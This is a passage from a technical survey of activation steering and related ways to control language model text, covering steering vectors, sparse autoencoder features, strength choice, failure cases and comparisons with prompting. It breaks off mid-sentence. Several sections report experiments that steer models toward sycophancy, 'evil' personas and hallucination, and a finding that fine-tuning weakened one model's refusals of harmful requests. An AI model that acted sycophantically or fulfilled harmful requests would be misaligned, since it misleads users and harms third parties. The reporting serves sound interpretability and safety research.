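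The classifiers in that method are *linear probes*, and the weights $w$ in a probe's score $w\cdot h+b$ can serve as a steering vector. However, a probe may give weight to one number in the hidden state only because it cancels noise in another. Such a direction separates the example texts well, but adding it to the hidden states may not make a new text more positive.

A developer can also train $v$ directly on the language-modelling loss, as with a learned prefix:

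$$\mathcal L(v)=-\sum_t\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};\;h^{(\ell)}+v)$$

Training adjusts only the vector $v$ to make the model more likely to produce the target text $y$. Unlike a prefix, the vector receives no attention weight. BiPO (Cao et al., 2024) instead trains the vector on preferences between responses.

*Representation fine-tuning*, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the added vector depend on the hidden state. Its main version replaces $h$ with

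$$h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

where $R$ has a few rows at right angles to one another, each of length 1. The method reads the state's position along these few directions, $Rh$, and replaces it with a trained function of the state, $Wh+b$. If $W=R$, the formula reduces to $h+R^\top b$, which is ordinary steering with a fixed vector. The language model's own weights stay frozen, despite the name.

A *sparse autoencoder*, the kind of network that Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas applied to attention queries, finds directions without any labels. It learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$, using only a few at a time:

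$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad h\approx\hat h=b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$, where the second term pushes most of the activations $z_j$ to zero. Each $d_j$ is a feature, and a person or language model can guess its meaning from the texts that activate it. To steer with a feature for praise, the developer can add $\alpha d_j$ at every step, as *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) does. The developer can instead hold the feature's activation at a chosen value $c$ by adding $(c-z_j)d_j$, as researchers at Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

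A feature that is active on positive texts does not necessarily make the model write positive text. Arad and colleagues found in 2025 that some features mainly respond to the input while others affect the output, and that choosing features by their effect on the output improves steering. However, simple baselines outperformed sparse-autoencoder features on AxBench, a steering benchmark.

### Steering at the last layer is a fixed bias

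At the last layer, a steering vector changes the logits directly, as in the method of Entesari and colleagues. Let $u_w$ be the output vector of word $w$, meaning its row in the unembedding matrix, and leave aside the rescaling that models apply before this step. The new logit is

$$u_w\cdot(h+\alpha v)=z_w+\alpha\,(u_w\cdot v)$$

In the soup example, let the dot products $u_w\cdot v$ be 1 for "delicious", 0.2 for "fine", −0.5 for "cold" and −1 for "awful". The exponentials of the original logits were 3, 4, 2 and 1. At strength 1, they become $3e^{1}$, $4e^{0.2}$, $2e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-1}$, or about 8.15, 4.89, 1.21 and 0.37. Dividing by their sum, 14.62, gives the new probabilities:

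| Next token | $u_w\cdot v$ | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 1 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| fine | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| cold | −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 | <0.01 |
| awful | −1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

The added term $\alpha(u_w\cdot v)$ does not depend on the text, so last-layer steering is a fixed bias on the logits. Adding the same bias directly to the logits gives the same result without changing the hidden states. "Delicious" gets the same bias after "The soup was" as after "The soup was anything but", where the word would make the review negative. In Bayes' rule, this replaces $p(a\mid x_{\le t})$, which depends on everything written so far, with one fixed factor per word.

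The rescaling divides both the original logits and the bias by roughly the length of $h+\alpha v$, so the size of the bias varies from text to text, but its pattern across words stays the same.

At earlier layers, steering can have different effects on different texts. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits as

$$W_U\,\operatorname{Norm}\big(h^{(\ell)}+\alpha v+R(\alpha)\big)$$

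where Norm is the rescaling and $R(\alpha)$ is everything that the later layers add. The vector still travels along the residual stream to the output, where it acts as a bias. But the later layers also read the changed state and respond to it together with the rest of the text. They can turn the same signal of praise into "delicious" after "The soup was" and "friendly" after "The waiter was". The change also reaches later tokens directly through the cache, whereas a vector added after the last layer affects them only through the word the model chooses.

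### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Developers usually choose the layer by trying several on held-out examples. The wedding vector worked even at the first of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, and its effect peaked at layer 6. Panickssery and colleagues found that the best layer for the behaviours they studied in Llama 2 7B was around 13 of 32. The hidden states of texts with and without a behaviour began to form separate groups about a third of the way through that model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steers character traits at layers 16 and 20 of another model with 7 billion weights, citing earlier evidence for middle to late layers. One plausible reason for the difference is that single words can reveal a topic, whereas a character trait depends on what whole sentences mean.

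Researchers agree less on which tokens to steer. Panickssery and colleagues don't steer the user's prompt, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer every token in it. Steering the prompt changes how the model processes the request as well as how it answers. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also considers steering only the last token of the input.

A steering strength has no meaning apart from its vector and layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the length of hidden states varies with depth and between models, so a strength that is negligible in one place is overwhelming in another. It therefore sets the strength as a fraction of each hidden state's own length:

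$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. At $\alpha=0.1$, a state of length 50 receives an addition of length 5, and a state of length 200 receives one of length 20.

This makes the added amounts comparable, but not their effects on the text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that the size of the difference between positive and negative examples explained almost none of the variation in how well the vectors steered ($R^2=0.002$). A developer therefore has to try several strengths and read the output to find a suitable one.

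### Why high strength breaks text

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived how the strength of the added direction affects word probabilities in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. As the strength rises, the total probability of words related to the attribute follows an S-shaped curve. Most individual words become more probable up to some strength and less probable beyond it, because a few words with the largest bias eventually take up most of the probability. Words unrelated to the attribute peak at lower strengths, which leaves a range where the attribute is common and the vocabulary is still varied. The best range differs between prompts.

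They also calculated how much worse the steered model predicts ordinary text. For small strengths, the loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\operatorname{Var}_{w\sim p}\big[u_w\cdot v\big]\;\alpha^2$$

averaged over contexts. The same variance appears in the KL guard of Entesari and colleagues. In the soup example the variance is 0.434, so the formula predicts an increase of 0.22 at strength 1, close to the exact value of 0.20. At strength 2 the exact value is already 0.70. Tests on eleven language models showed the same U-shaped curve around zero. A higher loss does not by itself mean worse writing, though, because a model that writes only praise must predict ordinary text less well.

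At very high strength, the prompt has little effect on the output. Suppose a hidden state has length 10, the added vector has length 1 and is at right angles to it, and later layers don't respond to the change. After rescaling, the part that carries the original state keeps 71% of its size at strength 10 and 5% at strength 200. In the limit, the logits depend only on $v$. At strength 200, the most probable words for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For impoliteness they included "stupid", but also "disrespectful" and "rude", which describe impoliteness more than they express it. Sometimes a punctuation mark became the most probable token and the output became incoherent.

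The usable range of steering strengths depends on the attribute. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) steered an 8-billion-weight Llama while it wrote summaries. With sentiment steering, summary quality held steady at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell continuously outside that range. With toxicity steering, quality dropped substantially above a strength of 1. The share of distinct two-word sequences was the measure most sensitive to moderate strengths, so repetition may be an early sign of too much steering.

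### Adjusting the strength while the model writes

Steering at a fixed strength changes the hidden states of an already enthusiastic sentence as much as those of a complaint. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* found that constant steering could produce output such as "Since Since Since", and proposed lowering the strength as the text goes on.

One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* makes the strength depend on each token's position along the steering direction, $\rho=h\cdot\hat v$. If $m$ marks the boundary between states with and without the attribute, the update is

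$$h\leftarrow h+2\alpha\,\max(0,\,m-\rho)\,\hat v$$

With $m=2$ and $\alpha=1$, a token at $\rho=-1$ moves by 6, a token at 1.9 moves by 0.2, and a token at 2.5 does not move. This reduces unnecessary changes, but it assumes that position along one direction is a good measure of whether the text needs steering.

Other methods estimate the need for steering differently. *One Token Can Be Enough* describes Dynamic Activation Composition, which compares the next-token probabilities with and without a strong trial intervention and steers weakly if they barely differ. *PERSONA* (2026) predicts the strength of each personality vector from the input, and on MMLU questions the predicted strengths were close to zero. Heyman and Vandeputte set a different strength for each token so that the hidden states resemble those a written prompt would produce.

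### Rotating the hidden state instead of adding to it

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of a hidden state. Some methods rotate the state towards the attribute and keep its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates it by a chosen angle within a fixed two-dimensional plane, so that everything at right angles to that plane stays the same. In another version, called spherical steering, the new state is

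$$h'=r\left(\gamma s+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,n\right)$$

Here $r$ is the hidden state's original length, $s$ is the steering direction, and $n$ is the direction of the part of the hidden state perpendicular to $s$. Both $s$ and $n$ have length 1. The number $\gamma$, from −1 to 1, sets how closely the new state aligns with $s$, and a given value produces the same alignment for every token.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that a hidden state's direction carries the attribute, which is the assumption behind the rotation methods. In tests on seven models with 1 to 70 billion weights, linear probes recognised sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness about as well from hidden states scaled to a common length as from the original ones. Probes given only the length did little better than chance.

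Keeping the state's length fixed still harmed the text when steering was strong. At $\gamma=0.7$, making the rotated state 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for sentiment and the other attributes changed by at most about 2.5 points. Rotating to $\gamma=0.7$ shrinks the part of the state perpendicular to $s$ to 71% of the total length. Simple addition to reach the same angle leaves that part unchanged and lengthens the whole state, by about 40% if the state had no component along $s$ before.

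Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a state of fixed length has less capacity for other information. Their result may instead reflect how strongly later layers can alter the steered state. The next block rescales its input, so it uses the same direction whether the state is long or short. But when a block adds its output to the stream, the same output changes a short state more than a long one.

### Where steering fails

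Steering can strengthen a behaviour on average while weakening it on some inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined individual inputs from 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. For each input, they subtracted the logit of the opposite answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, and measured how this difference changed with steering strength. In many datasets, the difference fell as steering strength increased for almost half of the inputs.

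The answer format accounted for part of the variation. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was "A" and others when it was "B", although both letters had been equally common in the examples. Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both Llama 2 7B and the larger Qwen 1.5 14B, so the attribute mattered more than the model. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked when the system or user prompt changed, but less well on average.

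Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the examples. Steering moved about a third of their inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across 36 datasets. It worked best when the differences between the paired examples pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Their mean is (0, 1), which changes only the second number, even though each pair differs mainly in the first. The cosine similarity between each difference and the mean is only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also attributes failures mainly to inconsistent directions, since the lengths of the differences varied little.

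Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were well separated. The near-zero correlation in *What Can We Actually Steer?* does not necessarily contradict this, because the two studies measured separation and steering differently. Braun and colleagues divided the distance between the groups by their spread, so a small gap between two tight groups counts as good separation. The 50-behaviour study used only the size of the difference. It also rated generated text, whereas Braun and colleagues compared logits on multiple-choice questions.

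Exact degrees of an attribute are especially hard to produce by steering. *SENSESHIFT* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steered models could replace one sentence in a story or review with a sentence of a given sentiment between −1 and 1. The correlation between the requested and the measured sentiment ranged from about 0 to 0.18. The new sentence was correctly positive, neutral or negative only 28% to 39% of the time, which is no better than always writing a positive sentence. The models had at most 3 billion weights, and a simple word-based program scored the sentiment. The results show that steering small models with one vector gives poor control over degree, but they don't show that it fails to make a text more positive overall.

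### Side effects and persona vectors

A vector for one attribute can change others. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steering towards toxicity also changed the sentiment of the summaries, while steering sentiment barely affected toxicity. This asymmetry makes sense if toxic text is nearly always negative but most negative text is not toxic.

*SteeringSafety* (2025) measured such side effects across three models and five steering methods. Of 990 changes in behaviours that the steering did not target, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were also larger, making up 84.3% of the sum of squared changes, which gives large changes more weight.

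Side effects are a particular concern with *persona vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 to control character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automatic procedure that can produce such a vector from a short description of the trait. The model answers questions under one instruction to show the trait and another to avoid it. The vector is the difference between the mean hidden states of the two sets of answers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used this approach for 53 traits. Developers can also monitor a trait without steering by measuring how far hidden states lie along its vector.

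In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted persona vectors for sycophancy and hallucination from the hidden states of three models during generation. Trait scores fell below 6%, and coherence stayed above 89% except in one Llama model, where subtracting the hallucination vector lowered it to 40%. But the unmodified models had trait scores of only 4% to 34%, so there was often little to suppress.

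They also studied *preventative steering*, in which a developer adds the vector while fine-tuning a model on data that show the trait, and removes it afterwards. The vector is meant to supply the trait during training so that the weights need not learn it. With the hallucination vector, every model kept at least 70% of the trait. Yet the share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-weight Qwen model fulfilled on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and the vector counteracted that damage more than it prevented hallucination.

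The sycophancy vector had smaller effects that differed between benchmarks. In the Llama model, harmful compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. MMLU scores and coherence barely changed in any of these experiments, so the usual checks for capability loss would have missed these effects. However, each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

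### Steering from predicted future behaviour

A steering vector derived from finished texts may capture how a model detects an attribute already in the text, rather than what leads the model to produce it. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, tested this on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. After each sentence, they had the model complete its response ten times and counted how often a given behaviour followed. They then trained probes to predict this frequency from the hidden state at the end of the sentence.

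The probes predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not with 64% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and behaviour. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already occurred, were worse at predicting it from the reasoning. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning and disappeared in the answers.

Kortukov and colleagues used the predictions to choose text. At each step the model writes several candidate sentences, and the method keeps the one after which a probe predicts the wanted behaviour is most likely. One test used personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 sided with that person 69.7% of the time. The method could lower this to 13.8% or raise it to 93.9%.

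This selection increased the same model's perplexity in one of 12 cases (six behaviours, each in both directions), while adding a difference-of-means vector increased it in nine. When Kortukov and colleagues limited the vector to strengths at which fewer than 10% of its outputs had format errors, the two methods changed behaviour by similar amounts. Selection also caused format errors in the dispute test, in 8% of answers in one direction and 15% in the other. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the vector had a stronger effect than selection on three behaviours but broke almost every output on the other three.

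Kortukov and colleagues argue that features that predict a behaviour are a more natural target for intervention than features that detect it. Their method reads hidden states without changing them and selects sentences at decoding. The better text quality may therefore come from choosing among sentences that the unmodified model wrote. It remains untested whether adding a vector based on the predictive features would work better than adding an ordinary steering vector.

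## Prompting and steering compared

A developer who wants enthusiastic restaurant reviews can write "Be enthusiastic" in the prompt or compute a steering vector for enthusiasm. Computing the vector takes much more work, so it is worthwhile only if steering controls the text better than an instruction does or degrades it less.

### The AxBench results

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared prompting and steering on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They steered each model at two layers and used 500 concepts per layer, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They took the concepts from the automatically written labels of sparse-autoencoder features. The model had to answer an ordinary request and work the concept into its answer. For prompting, they put an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the request. GPT-4o-mini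 wrote 72 example answers per concept for the methods that need training.

A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it responded to the request ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/r+1/f}$$

or zero if any rating is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples from their own tests with this scale. With a feature for alcohol, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. Its ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. With a feature for China, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. The ratings were 2 for the concept, 0 for the request and 1 for fluency, so the score was 0, although the ordinary average would have been 1. A method therefore cannot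 make up for ignoring the request by mentioning the concept more often.

For each method and concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the one that scored best on five requests, and reported its score on five others. This favours steering because the prompts had no such tuning, although five requests are few for a reliable choice.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
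|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| Low-rank representation fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| Rank-1 representation fine-tuning | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Rank-1 representation fine-tuning trains a single direction to detect the concept as well as produce it, and then steers by adding that direction.

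Prompting leads on average only because of its results on the larger model. On the smaller one, low-rank representation fine-tuning did just as well. The likely reason is that the larger model, with 9 billion weights, follows instructions better, which helps prompting but not the other methods.

Linear probes scored 0.940 at distinguishing texts with a concept from texts without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were poor at producing concepts, scoring only 0.098 when used as steering vectors.

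AxBench tests how well methods insert topics into a response, and many of these topics are narrow and unrelated to the request. Its results may not apply to attributes such as politeness, which affect how an answer is written more than what it mentions.

### A defence of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because the automatic labels often describe features badly. They labelled features with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. A feature matched a tag if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others. They then dropped features with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches.

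With tags from several of the forums, steering Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (around 0.6). When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their original labels, the results largely agreed with AxBench, so the improvement seems to come from better labels and features. Jørgensen and Hansen also present choosing a strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe doing the same.

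The selection makes the test easier because it starts from features that work and then matches a concept to each. A developer starts from a concept, and the autoencoder may have no good feature for it. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

Prompting keeps its lead in the reply. According to the reply's subtitle, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but they approached the LoRA baseline, which scored little more than half as much as prompting on the same model. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge this, and suggest that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train models to follow prompts. This training helps explain the gap, but a user choosing between the two methods still benefits from it.

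Some of the individual scores are doubtful. Steered with a feature for ornithology, Gemma described Walt Disney as a plain bird that grew up among finches and sparrows in Argentina, but the judge gave this text 0 on whether it included the concept.

### Training better vectors

Steering scored poorly in AxBench partly because of how the vectors were made. A vector trained directly on the example answers, with its strength fixed at 1 during training, had the lowest score of all, 0.024 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-weight model. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the strength together with the direction, which raised the score at the same layer to 0.821 and removed the need to search for a strength afterwards.

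Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors to imitate a prompt. They ran the same response through the model with and without a steering instruction before it. The difference between the two hidden states at each token is the effect of the instruction there. For sycophancy, this effect was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could still become more or less sycophantic. Their method therefore computes a separate strength from each hidden state:

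$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\alpha\,\max(0,\;w\cdot h_i+b)\,v$$

Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $v$ at every layer so that the steered hidden states come close to the prompted ones. At layer 20 of the two Gemma models, AxBench scores were:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained to imitate a prompt, constant strength, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
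| Trained to imitate a prompt, constant strength, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained to imitate a prompt, strength set per token, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Most of the improvement over the difference of means came from the new training objective and from acting on all layers. Setting the strength separately for each token added less than 0.1, and at a single layer of the larger model it made almost no difference (0.900 compared with 0.903).

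Steering vectors trained to imitate prompting can beat it here because they learned from example answers by GPT-4o-mini, which were better than Gemma's own. On the smaller model, the gain came with a noticeable drop in how well the answers addressed the request.

In another test, Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models with 3 to 8 billion weights towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, and compared the methods at equal coherence. The per-token method had a clear advantage only on Qwen2.5 7B, the model on which prompting was weakest. Its average trait score there was 83.9 out of 100, against 71.6 for prompting. On the other two models, the per-token method scored 92.5 against 91.5 for prompting, and 96.4 against 95.7.

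In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Kang and colleagues (2026) also build steering from the effects of prompts, using interventions that follow a prompt's contributions to attention.

### Changing a token instead of adding one

A prompt adds tokens to the text, while steering changes the hidden states of tokens already there. *One Token Can Be Enough* proves that, for a single attention head, changing one token can have exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token.

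Suppose a head reads the text with a fixed query. Let the last token of the text have the value $v_n$, and let $a_n$ be the exponential of its attention score. An added prompt token has $v_p$ and $a_p$. In the attention average, these two tokens together add $a_nv_n+a_pv_p$ to the numerator and $a_n+a_p$ to the denominator. One token would contribute the same amounts if it had

$$a'=a_n+a_p,\qquad v'=\frac{a_nv_n+a_pv_p}{a_n+a_p}$$

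The soup example shows this with numbers. A prefix with an exponential of 2 and the value (0, 2) changed the head's output from (0.75, 0) to (0.6, 0.4). Without the prefix, "was" has an exponential of 1 and the value (0, 0). Suppose steering changes these to 3 and (0, 4/3). The exponentials of "The", "soup" and "was" are then 1, 6 and 3, and the output is

$$0.6\,(1,0)+0.3\,(0,\tfrac43)=(0.6,\,0.4)$$

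Steering has to achieve both changes by adding one vector $\Delta$ to the token's hidden state $h_n$. The proof builds it from two parts:

$$\Delta=\frac{a_p}{a_n+a_p}\,(h_p-h_n)+\beta z$$

The first part moves the hidden state towards the prompt token's hidden state, $h_p$, just far enough to produce the value $v'$. The second part corrects the attention weight. Its direction $z$ leaves the token's value unchanged but changes how well the token's key matches the query, and $\beta$ is set so that the exponential becomes $a'$. The theorem requires such a direction to exist, which is usually a mild condition. A head's value vectors have far fewer dimensions than the hidden states, so many directions leave the value unchanged.

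The theorem assumes that the query and all other hidden states stay fixed, but in a real model a change at one layer alters the queries and hidden states at later layers. The proof also leaves out positional information and the rescaling before each block. Different heads may need different vectors, and there may be no single $\Delta$ that works for all of them. The result therefore applies to one step of the computation and does not show that steering and prompting are equivalent over a whole forward pass.

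The vector $\Delta$ also depends on the query, so a vector built for one text may not match the prompt's effect on another. For a single prompt token, only query changes along one or two directions cause a mismatch, and the error grows at most in proportion to the size of those changes. Longer prompts add more such directions. Consistent with this, errors tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens in measurements on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, an open model.

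### Steering only the first few tokens

A developer adds a prompt once, and it influences the whole reply. *One Token Can Be Enough* tests whether steering can do the same. Its method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. Despite its name, the method does not use learned prefixes. Its effect can persist because the altered keys and values stay in the cache and the words chosen under their influence become part of the text.

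The tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positive text and writing politely, with capability loss measured on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In the other two, the model solved mathematics problems and had to end with the answer in a typeset box for one task and in plain text for the other. Accuracy on these problems measured capability.

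Steering only one to five tokens often kept much of the control that came from steering every token, with less capability loss. In the safety task, this may be because a reply that opens with "Sorry" tends to continue as a refusal without further steering. That cannot be the whole explanation, because brief steering also affected the format of final answers that came after long solutions. The experiments do not separate the effect of the altered cache from that of the words already written.

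A higher strength can partly replace a longer intervention. If steering adds $\lambda v$ to several tokens, the matching strength for one token $j$ alone is approximately

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i a_i}{a_j}$$

where the sum runs over all the steered tokens. If five tokens receive equal attention, steering just one of them takes five times the strength. This formula predicted the strength that best reproduced the attention output, but that strength need not be the best for controlling the text.

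Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering gave stronger control on safety and plain-text answers. The two answer formats probably differed because models usually put mathematical answers in a box, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome this default. The vector for plain text came from the difference between hidden states with and without that instruction. Steering could therefore apply the instruction's average effect more strongly than the instruction itself did.

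The comparison was not quite even, because each prompt was a single short instruction, such as "Respond with clearly positive sentiment," while the researchers used 50 examples to choose the layer and strength for steering. A more carefully written prompt might have narrowed steering's lead on safety and plain text. The researchers also chose the additive method's strength from only four values, each ten times the one before, so continuous steering might have compared better with brief steering at a strength in between.

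Bao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about brief steering with vectors trained for the purpose. They changed only four tokens, the first two and the last two of the prompt. The table gives AxBench scores together with accuracy on short versions of MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the model was also trying to include a concept:

| Model and method | AxBench | MMLU | GSM8K |
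|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, no control | – | 74.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompting | 1.075 | 62.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, four tokens steered | 0.905 | 56.2% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, all tokens steered | 0.886 | 41.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, no control | – | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, prompting | 1.060 | 63.8% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, four tokens steered | 1.102 | 59.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, all tokens steered | 0.982 | 39.2% | 6.9% |

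Steering every token almost eliminated the models' ability to solve the mathematics problems. Steering four tokens preserved most of it, but prompting preserved more. Prompting still lowered accuracy, since working an unrelated topic into a solution is itself a distraction. The Qwen scores on AxBench cover only 100 concepts, so steering's small lead over prompting on Qwen is less certain than the gap on Gemma.

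### Prompts as evidence, vectors as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues give an account of what happens when a developer uses both methods together. They assume that the model holds a degree of belief $p$ that the text it is writing has a certain attribute. With $N$ examples of the attribute in the prompt and steering strength $\alpha$, they write

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+a\,\alpha+\gamma N^{\kappa}$$

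Here $b$ is the model's initial leaning, $a$ is the effect of the steering vector, and $\gamma$ is the effect of the examples. The exponent $\kappa$ is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. Steering shifts the total by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, which is why the paper describes it as a change to the prior.

The belief passes one half when the right-hand side reaches zero. With the invented values $b=-4$, $a=1$, $\gamma=1$ and $\kappa=0.5$, this takes 16 examples without steering, because $\sqrt{16}=4$. It takes 9 examples at strength 1, 4 at strength 2 and 25 at strength −1. Near this threshold, a small change in either the prompt or the strength can change the model's behaviour sharply.

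Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. The model read up to 128 example answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and then answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average answers at steering strengths that were not used to fit it. Results were similar for two other models with 7 and 9 billion weights.

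The close fit supports the idea that the effects of examples and steering add together. It is weaker evidence that the model holds such a belief, since the formula has four adjustable numbers and many systems produce S-shaped curves. The account covers only attributes that are either present or absent, and it fails at high steering strengths. For Phi-4-mini, the vectors had no clear effect.

Prompting and steering are not interchangeable, even if they influence the same belief. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) searches for ordinary prompts that would give a model the same hidden states as steering, and presents evidence that none exist. This is compatible with the theorem about single tokens, which is about matching the output of one attention head rather than all the hidden states. Because steering can produce hidden states that no text produces, it may be able to override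 habits that are hard to change with instructions. These states probably also contribute to the damage at high steering strengths, since the later layers were never trained on them.

### When to use which

Prompting is the better choice for most attributes that a person can state in words, especially if the model must also solve a difficult task. It has a particular advantage when an instruction contains details. "Include two sections" and "include three sections" need different behaviour, and one steering vector for sections cannot express the number. Of the 12 types of formatting instruction that Heyman and Vandeputte took from IFEval, five had details of this kind. The share of instructions that each model followed was:

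| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |
| Steering at all layers, strength set per token | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| Prompting plus steering at one layer | 89.8% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 93.1% |

With the five types that need details excluded, steering at all layers beat prompting on three of the four models. The combination in the last row beat prompting on every model, by 7 to 24 points, as expected if the effects of prompts and vectors add up. It also reduced coherence, by 6 points out of 100 for Mistral but only 0.2 for Gemma 2 9B. If a model follows an instruction only some of the time, a developer with access to its hidden states can therefore keep the prompt and add a vector.

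The case for steering is stronger when the instruction conflicts with the model's own habits, as with plain-text answers, or with another part of the prompt. When Bao and colleagues modified users' requests to include demands to suppress the concept, prompting was the easiest method to override. Vectors added to every token were the hardest to override, but they also harmed mathematical performance the most. Steering only four tokens gave a better balance between resistance to these demands and mathematical performance.

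Steering may also be better for removing an attribute. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept to a text but failed at removing one. Prompting may fail partly because an instruction to avoid a subject has to mention it. The same study found that instruction tuning makes models more resistant to steering, so a steering vector that works on a model trained only to continue text may have less effect on a chatbot.

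These recommendations rest on results from models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, which show no steady trend with size that could be extended to larger models. Prompting improved greatly between the two Gemma models, but on Qwen2.5 32B a trained vector scored slightly higher than prompting. Larger models may follow instructions so well that steering adds little, or they may have stronger tendencies that only steering can override.

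## Reweighting the next-token probabilities

After each forward pass, reweighting multiplies the probability of every candidate token by a factor for the attribute and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This factor can depend on the text so far, whereas steering at the last layer gives every word a fixed bias.

### The exact rule

Written out with its denominator, Bayes' rule for a single token is

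$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;p(a\mid x_{\le t})}{p(a\mid x_{<t})}$$

The chance $p(a\mid x_{\le t})$ that the finished text will have the attribute is an average over every way $y$ in which the uncontrolled model might complete it:

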